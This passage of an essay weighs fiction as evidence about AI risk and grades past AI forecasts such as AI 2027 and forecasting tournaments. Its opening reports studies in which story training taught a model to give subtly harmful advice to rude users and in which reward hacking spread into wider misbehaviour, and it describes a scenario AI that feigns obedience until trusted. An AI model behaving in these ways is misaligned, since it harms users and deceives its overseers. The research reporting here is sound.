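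Models can also pick up bad behaviour from stories with no AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of these, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, but never when the user stayed polite. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

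In a further experiment, helpful characters talked about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model mostly picked up the habit of the helpful characters, who resembled it more. If this also holds for fictional machines, an eager assistant like Leinster's Joe could influence models more than Čapek's rebels do. But the experiments used only human characters and concentrated the stories at the end of the model's training, whereas a novel is normally a tiny part of the text a model learns from.

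Stories and documents also have a limited effect on what a model learns later. Models sometimes learn to earn rewards by cheating on a task, and this can lead to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The researchers hoped that a model that believed this could learn to cheat without misbehaving in other ways, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

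## What a story or a scenario is evidence of

Nobody knows how often fiction comes true, but people still use it to argue about AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) recalls that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard about was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He takes the dangers of AI very seriously, but he objects to using any of these stories as a starting point.

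### Why a story is not an observation

An observation is evidence about the world because we would probably have seen something else if the world had been different. A screenwriter can make a machine start a nuclear war whether or not a real one would. Yudkowsky compares asking "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" with asking whether the same thing led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. Viewers treat the film as a historical case from somewhere similar to Earth, though few treat it as a prophecy. Yudkowsky deliberately made this kind of mistake in his own essay by calling *The Matrix* an "example", and later pointed out that it is not an example of anything.

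Stories also leave out uncertainty. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which a man boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus (45%). Readers wouldn't enjoy such a story, so a novelist has to pick one weapon and one ending even with no idea which is most likely, while a forecaster can say "I don't know".

A film can also narrow a discussion before it starts. People who begin with *The Matrix* tend to ask who would win a war between humans and robots. They are less likely to ask whether there would be a war, or how many kinds of artificial mind are possible. Yudkowsky doesn't measure how far films shift people's estimates, so the size of this effect is a guess, but the point about observations doesn't depend on it.

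### Futures that make good plots

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), describes a related error, good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Bostrom suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with no successor. This may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch.

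Bostrom would correct for this bias by giving dull possibilities more probability and dramatic ones less. He thinks this might raise the total risk of human extinction or similar disasters, but it could also lower it. Suppose someone gives a robot war a 4% chance and a quiet extinction 1%. If the correction halves the first and doubles the second, the total falls from 5% to 4%. If it halves the first and quadruples the second, the total rises to 6%. The correction should also raise the probability of dull futures without a disaster, such as one in which AI improves slowly and people get used to it.

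Bostrom only supposes that fiction shapes our intuitions, and he calls the research on how people perceive risk "messy". His argument gives a reason to look for possibilities that nobody has filmed, but no figure for how much to adjust.

### How far a story can move a belief

Although a story's events are not observations, the fact that somebody wrote the story is one, so it has a likelihood ratio. Writers like rebellious machines because they make good drama, so they would probably have written about them either way. Suppose such a story had a 96% chance of appearing if machines will one day escape human control, and an 80% chance if they won't. The ratio is 0.96/0.80 = 1.2, and someone who started at 10% would calculate:

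(1 : 9) × 1.2 = 1.2 : 9, or about 12%

Even a ratio of 1.2 requires some connection between the writer and the future. For example, the writer might have noticed something about machines that also makes the danger real.

Many stories about the same event aren't much stronger evidence than one. If ten stories were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, their combined ratio would be 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which would raise a probability of 10% to 41%. But writers borrow from one another and publishers buy what sold before, so a tenth novel about a robot revolt may show only that the first nine were popular.

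An author's expertise can make a story more informative, though less than one might expect. Yudkowsky describes a discussion in which somebody cited Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to increase intelligence much. The person's reason was that Tunç Blumenthal, the novel's most technologically advanced character, didn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real. He accepts that Vinge's choice to write the character that way is some evidence, but Vinge may have made it for reasons unrelated to what he actually expected.

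Suppose Vinge is right about such questions 60% of the time, and his characters match his expectations 60% of the time. If the links do little, the chance that he writes a weak character is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If they do a lot, the chance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. The likelihood ratio is 52/48, or about 1.08, so a reader who was 50% confident that the links do little would move to only 52% after reading about a weak character. If Vinge stated that view directly in an essay, the ratio would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the same reader would move to 60%.

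*Learning from counterfactuals* is a post about what people can learn from events that never happened. One commenter on it sees no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as nobody mixes up what it refers to. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. *Marooned in Realtime* is good evidence about what Vinge could imagine, but weak evidence about brains and computers.

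### Adding a possibility to the list

Stories are more useful for suggesting possibilities than for showing that they are probable. *Learning from counterfactuals* mentions the writer Wei Dai's idea of "fictional insight", where fiction introduces readers to a hypothesis or a way of thinking that they hadn't considered.

Suppose a forecaster has divided all their probability among three futures, then reads a novel that describes a fourth. Based on what they already know about technology and politics, they give the fourth future 5%. The novel raised their probability from zero only by giving them an idea they hadn't considered, so a second novel with the same plot should change nothing. A more careful forecaster would have kept some probability for "something else" from the start, and could take the 5% from there.

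Choosing which futures to consider can matter more than judging them afterwards. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* might need 100 bits to reach even odds. After 98 bits the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and five more bits bring them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Nearly all the evidence is needed to single out that future from an enormous number of others. Someone who takes it from a film and asks whether it will happen starts without that evidence. A good test is whether a person who knew the same facts, but had never seen the film, would have thought of this future.

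A written scenario can also expose assumptions that a general argument leaves unstated. Herman Kahn's first aim for his method was to stretch the imagination. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Kahn and Anthony Wiener defended the imagined worlds in *The Year 2000* as specific examples "with which one can disagree as well as agree".

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, can serve the same purpose. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers think they can control it, then kills nearly everyone. The plot works only if people can't tell an obedient AI from one that is pretending. A reader who thinks tests would reveal the difference can see exactly where they disagree with the scenario, which is harder with the bare claim that AI is dangerous. But the scenario contains no evidence about whether such tests would work.

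### Why added detail is persuasive

The detail that makes a scenario useful for discussion can also make it seem more likely than it is. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, because each event happens whenever both do. Judging the combination more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it.

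Some of the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. So Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the combination higher. Changing the wording to "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" reduced the share who made the error to 57%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

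Tversky and Kahneman also tested predictions. One group estimated the chance of an event, while another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. These are the average estimates, calculated as geometric means:

| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America in 1983 drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |
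| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% in 1983 | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

Students judged the flood question, and participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul judged the diplomatic one. Most of these participants were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Their average probability estimate for the invasion and the suspension together was more than three times their average for the suspension alone.

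The forecasters have a partial defence. Each saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a plausible cause that the first had overlooked. If so, the first group's 0.14% was too low, and the scenario was useful because it added a possibility. The students who saw both statements about Linda side by side don't have this defence. A reader who finds a scenario surprisingly plausible should check whether it has revealed a neglected cause, and whether the outcome alone now seems at least as probable as the whole story.

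People make the error much less often when they estimate how many cases out of 100 fit each description. A reader could therefore imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many contain the outcome, then how many of those follow the scenario.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, another essay by Yudkowsky, applies the finding to futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. Those details should lower a reader's confidence in the prediction before the outcome is known, but they also make the prediction easier to score.

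### The path and the outcome

Small doubts about each step of a scenario accumulate. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole path is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

If a scenario depends on ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. At 95% per step, it has about a 60% chance. A reader who finds every step fairly convincing can easily overestimate the chance that the whole scenario happens.

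The outcome may still be much more probable than the path. Suppose 15 other paths lead to the same outcome, each with a 2% chance, and at most one of the 16 paths can happen. The ten-step path contributes about 11% and the others contribute 30%, so the outcome has a probability of about 41%. Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives the probability of the outcome only if the outcome requires every step.

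Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probabilities from scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. It underrates equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Applied to AI, this could make people too confident that a plan for keeping it under control will work, since many different things could go wrong. But a failed plan isn't necessarily a catastrophe, because people may notice the failure and fix it. An estimate of the danger has to include that chance.

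Kahn and Wiener understood that the most likely future can still be unlikely. They built "surprise-free" projections by continuing current trends, but thought that a complete absence of surprises might be the most surprising thing that could happen. They wrote that such a projection might have a probability of much less than one in a hundred and still be more likely than any of 999 other possible futures. For example, it might have a 0.5% chance while the others average about 0.1%. Muehlhauser therefore doesn't count a projection as a failed forecast if the world turned out differently. If one had roughly matched the year 2000, he would have taken that as slight evidence in favour of the method.

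The same confusion can arise over dates. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027 was the modal (most likely) year for *AI 2027*'s forecasters, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 12% to 2027, 11% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 9% to 2030 and 8% to 2031, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has an 88% chance of happening later or never, and the median is 2031.

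Pinker opens with the scenario's description of how AI kills humanity: in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts the survivors with drones. He then cites an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, that AI has a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. Alexander's estimate covers every way AI could kill everyone, and it would be absurdly high for that particular sequence of events. A reader who rejects the story's details therefore still has to assess the estimate separately, and the vividness of those details is no reason to accept it.

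### Whether AI risk "sounds like science fiction"

Several critics compared warnings about AI with fiction in autumn 2026. Ball (2026) makes the comparison in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, complains of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" but thinks many other risks from AI are real. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms.

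A claim's resemblance to science fiction counts against it only if false claims resemble science fiction more often than true ones do. Perhaps they do, because dramatic false claims spread easily. If 60% of false claims about powerful new technologies sounded like a film plot, and 40% of true ones did, the likelihood ratio would be 40/60, or two thirds. The resemblance would then lower the claim's probability from 10% to about 7%, which is too small a change to justify dismissing it. Nobody has measured either percentage, and the real ratio could be closer to 1.

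Atomic weapons show that a scenario's resemblance to fiction does little to settle whether it will happen. In 1914 they existed only in Wells's novel. Someone who rejected the whole idea as fiction would have correctly ruled out a bomb that kept exploding for weeks, but would also have missed that an atomic weapon would destroy a city.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls most of the scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which ends up using human bodies as raw material. This is a good objection to anyone who expects that to happen, but the thought experiment illustrates a more general claim, that a capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great harm as a side effect. Showing that the scenario is absurd doesn't refute that claim, just as inventing the scenario didn't support it.

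Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), makes its argument without a story: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will exceed humans. Alexander says the argument needs nothing more complicated. Provided that progress continues, this answers the complaint that superintelligence belongs in novels, but it doesn't show that such a system would want to harm people or would succeed.

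Other critics object to the source of the story. Another article by Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributes the idea that AI could destroy humanity to the AI industry. If companies would issue such warnings whether or not they were true, the warnings would have a likelihood ratio near 1, which would be a reason to ignore them but not to believe the opposite.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the worry isn't just marketing, but it doesn't rule out an influence from fiction, since academics and future company leaders also watch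 films.

The reverse claim, that fiction predicted the danger and so deserves to be believed, has the same weakness. A reader could cite *Erewhon* or *R.U.R.* as an early warning, but fiction also contains obedient robots. If AI turns out to be harmless, people will be able to cite stories that predicted that instead. Because someone could find a matching story under either outcome, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

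### When a resemblance deserves a check

When a belief resembles a plot, it is still fair to check where the belief came from. The check matters most when the believer can't argue for it without mentioning a film, or when the details serve the drama. Robots that hate their makers, a long war between armies and a last-minute rescue are suspicious because writers need villains, suspense and endings whatever the real risk is.

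One way to check is to remove everything a novelist might have added. Without the spray, the drones and the date, the ending of *AI 2027* depends on the claims that an AI could become able to kill nearly everyone, that it would have a reason to, and that people would fail to notice or stop it in time. Each claim needs support from outside the scenario, such as experiments on AI systems or the history of security failures. If that support is good, the plot's familiarity doesn't matter, but readers should assign a lower probability to any claim that seems convincing only as part of the story.

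Reassuring beliefs need the same check. In "A Logic Named Joe", the trouble ends when somebody unplugs the machine. Anyone confident that people could always switch off a dangerous AI should ask whether that confidence comes from knowing how data centres and networks operate or from stories like this one.

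## How predictions about AI itself have done

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. Sceptics often quote this forecast, but a single famous forecast, whether right or wrong, isn't representative of AI predictions in general.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a wider sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made. Experts gave dates much like those from non-experts, and much like those that had already passed without human-level AI arriving.

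Every predicted date for human-level AI that had passed by 2012 was wrong, because it did not exist then. This is good evidence that people who named dates knew little about the timing, but it doesn't show how likely human-level AI was to arrive later, because the hit rate would have been zero whether it was ten years away or a thousand.

More recent forecasters have often answered narrower questions, such as what score the best model will get on a certain test by a certain date. The answers are known within a few years, and the forecasts can turn out too high or too low.

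### Tournaments and surveys

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting site Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) used them to test whether the site's combined forecasts had predicted progress that was too fast or too slow. Each forecast spread its probability over a range of values, so Prieto could check where in that range the true value fell. If the forecasts were unbiased, about as many true values should fall above the forecast's median as below it.

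Prieto found no overall bias in the tournament's forecasts, but only because errors in opposite directions balanced out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though this could be due to chance. Prieto doubts that some questions measured AI progress at all, since one set concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

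Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. About 70% of all the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range, which is an easy baseline.

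The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared specialists with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

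| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four questions had been independent, these results would have been about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than a single question, which gives a ratio of between 2 and 4.

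Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists, when the actual amount was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so predicting no change might not have worked for AI.

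Surveys of researchers reach many more people, but they mostly ask about events much further in the future. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

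The wording of the question affects the answers even more. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the full automation of every occupation the same chance until 2116. A machine that could do every task could do every job, so it's hard to see how both dates can be right. In the survey a year earlier, the first date was 2060, which suggests that these answers are too unstable to take literally.

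One forecast in the 2024 survey has already proved badly wrong. According to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of those problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd says he had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast was closer, but its date was still fourteen years off.

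### A survey about a single year

The most precise test so far covers only 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI capabilities, asked 421 people to forecast results for the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
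| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. This is a much better record than in the 2022 tournament, but the forecasts covered a shorter period and the respondents were an unusual group. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Later respondents also had an easier task, because OpenAI's o3 model sharply raised two of the starting scores during the survey, to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

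People who expected human-level AI soon forecast higher scores on some benchmarks, but they were no more accurate overall than people who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's test scores very well and still be wrong about what they imply.

Forecasts for 2026 have again been too low. Todd joined the monthly expert panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. METR, a testing organisation, measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long the longest such horizon would be at the end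 of the year, and all three groups expected three to four hours. According to Todd, a model had already reached three hours in April.

By then the superforecasters, who had previously expected slower progress than the experts, expected faster progress. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

### Why most of these forecasts were too slow

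Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated AI progress. AI began improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a model improves steadily, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one period is more likely to double from 10% to 20% in a later one than to gain another two points and reach 12%.

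Part of the pattern arises because forecasts that are much too slow are the first to be proved wrong. If someone says in 2024 that AI will solve a great mathematical problem in 2054, events in 2026 can show that the date was too late, but nothing before 2054 can show that it was too early. Forecasts for a fixed date don't have this bias, and the errors in those for the end of 2025 were smaller and more mixed. But the 2022 tournament's benchmark questions also had fixed dates, so the bias can't explain the whole pattern.

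A sample of well-known predictions gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven, and only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were all too fast:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
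- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

One success in five is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so the 20% means little. The direction of the misses is more informative, because Todd also finds that company leaders were the main group to expect too much. By Todd's estimate, what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. The most prominent predictions therefore give the impression that people expect too much from AI, although surveys suggest that they expect too little.

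The State of AI Report falls between the two. It made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The report chose and graded its own predictions, but it published each list before the year it covered, so it couldn't leave out the failures.

### Three scenarios and their graders

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of how AI might develop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. However, Alexander co-wrote the sequel, and he is giving an overall impression rather than a count of correct and incorrect predictions. Readers who judge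 by overall impression can remember the chatbots and overlook the misses, such as the prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into rival ideological territories.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the series' predictions, interpreting them as a careful reader would have in 2024. The scorecard relied heavily on the AI model Claude for research, and its author runs a website that keeps the grades up to date.

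| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each contribute about a threefold gain a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Freely available models fall behind, leaving the United States a lasting lead | Wrong |
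| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Most of the three predictions graded "on track" have yet to come due, so three on track and one wrong doesn't amount to a 75% hit rate. The one failure is also open to dispute. The grader put freely available models only three to six months behind the best private ones, but a commenter replied that they were much further behind and that the private companies clearly had a lead worth paying for. The grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge, and had already promised to reopen the verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Few graders set such a condition in advance, though it is good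 practice.

According to the scorecard, AI revenue was also well behind Aschenbrenner's rough projection of $100 billion a year. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that figure by July. Whether that fulfils the prediction depends on whether Aschenbrenner meant one company's revenue or the combined revenue of several.

*AI 2027* has been graded in the most detail, mostly by the people who wrote it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calculates a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario had its leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. It took six months to make two months' predicted progress, which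 on the simplest calculation is a pace of about a third.

The overall figure in February 2026 was about 0.65, but it depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so averaging all fifteen gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. To its credit, the assessment used a less flattering method, averaging by category to keep computing power from dominating, and got 0.58 to 0.66.

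One entry shows how hard it is to say what a scenario predicted. The published graph of coding time horizons contained an error, so it didn't match the model behind it. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but 1.04 times the pace the model implied.

When the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in August 2026, the pace had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of that increase reflects faster progress, but the project had also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two figures cover different sets of predictions. The project rated the scenario's account of early 2026, when AI automates much of coding, as very accurate. It rated the account of mid-2026 lower because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the story described.

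Measuring pace works for quantities that are rising towards a predicted level, but not for events that never happen or developments that go in a different direction. An evaluator has to score the scenario's political claims separately to know whether they are right.

### Scoring five claims from *AI 2027*

The five claims below cover different subjects, and all were due in 2025. The facts come mostly from the authors' own grading, but the verdicts use the same categories as the older predictions.

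| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Wrong |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion a year | Right |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October | Near miss |
| In late 2025 the leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most | Wrong |
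| Models no longer misbehave as shockingly as in 2023 and 2024 unless users encourage them | The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts | Ambiguous |

The hit rate is one in three if we leave out the near miss and the ambiguous claim, 20% if we count both as failures, and 60% if we count both as successes. With only five claims, not chosen at random, none of these figures is an estimate for the whole scenario. The table leaves out claims that were already true in April 2025, such as that the leading company trains models to follow a written specification of their behaviour, which the authors admit was an easy prediction.

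The fourth verdict is less certain than it looks. One reader asked how the authors could measure the leader's advantage without saying which company was leading, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

Comparing the predictions with a no-change baseline tells us more about them than counting how many came true. Someone who had predicted no change would have put the SWE-bench score at 72%, much closer to the result than the scenario's 85%, but would have been far off on revenue. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was earning about $5.5 billion a year at the end of 2024, so predicting $18 billion took some insight or boldness.

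### Why people remember these scenarios

People rediscovered *What 2026 Looks Like* because much of it came true. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop where other participants also described possible futures, and hardly anyone cites theirs. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how well such scenarios do in general, just as the best record among a thousand guessers is weak evidence that guessing works.

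*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement because many people were already watching him when it appeared, so its results count whether good or bad. He did well: the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasters were too slow by a larger margin.

The scenario also became famous before anyone could check its predictions, partly because of its vivid endings and alarming date. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, which appeared two months earlier, has had far less attention. A disagreement within the project, which the story doesn't reveal, has also had far less attention. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coding AI to take about three times as long as the other contributors did.

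Predictions of slow change are easy to forget and hard to grade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the economy over decades. They gave few numbers for particular years, which leaves much less to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios to *AI 2027*. An evaluator could build a useful sample from the entries if it included the losing ones.

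### Revenue, the wider economy and harm

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue even more consistently than they have AI's test scores. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be bringing in a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even if revenue had tripled in a year from the correct figure, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

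In 2026, the superforecasters on the monthly panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. By Todd's account, the companies passed that before August. Even *AI 2027* was too low, predicting that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

AI's effect on the whole economy has been much smaller. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in output or employment by now. They deserve only limited credit, because predicting no change over a year or two is usually safe. The lack of a large change is also consistent with the growth in revenue, because $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of the American economy. Companies can do far better than anyone expected for some time before it shows in national statistics.

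Predictions about public opinion erred the other way. The AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project calls its prediction about public attention its biggest error, but wonders whether it picked the wrong measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though the poll hardly moved. A poll about the single most important problem will miss people who worry about AI but worry more about prices.

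For harm there is very little to score. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, from its framework, and raised the other three:

| Risk | Median probability of a higher rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | Raised |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Raised |
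| Models acting autonomously | 65% | Raised |

These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than assigning 50% to every question. The largest error concerned weapons. Many respondents doubted that models could give beginners meaningful help with them, but OpenAI concluded that they could. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, and a company's rating measures what a model might enable, not the damage people have done with it.

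Forecasts of the worst harms remain untested, and forecasters' accuracy on other questions doesn't help to choose between them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well participants in the 2022 tournament had predicted the resolved questions and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. More of the tournament's questions, including some on pandemics and nuclear weapons, resolve in 2030.

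### Where forecasters stood in December 2026

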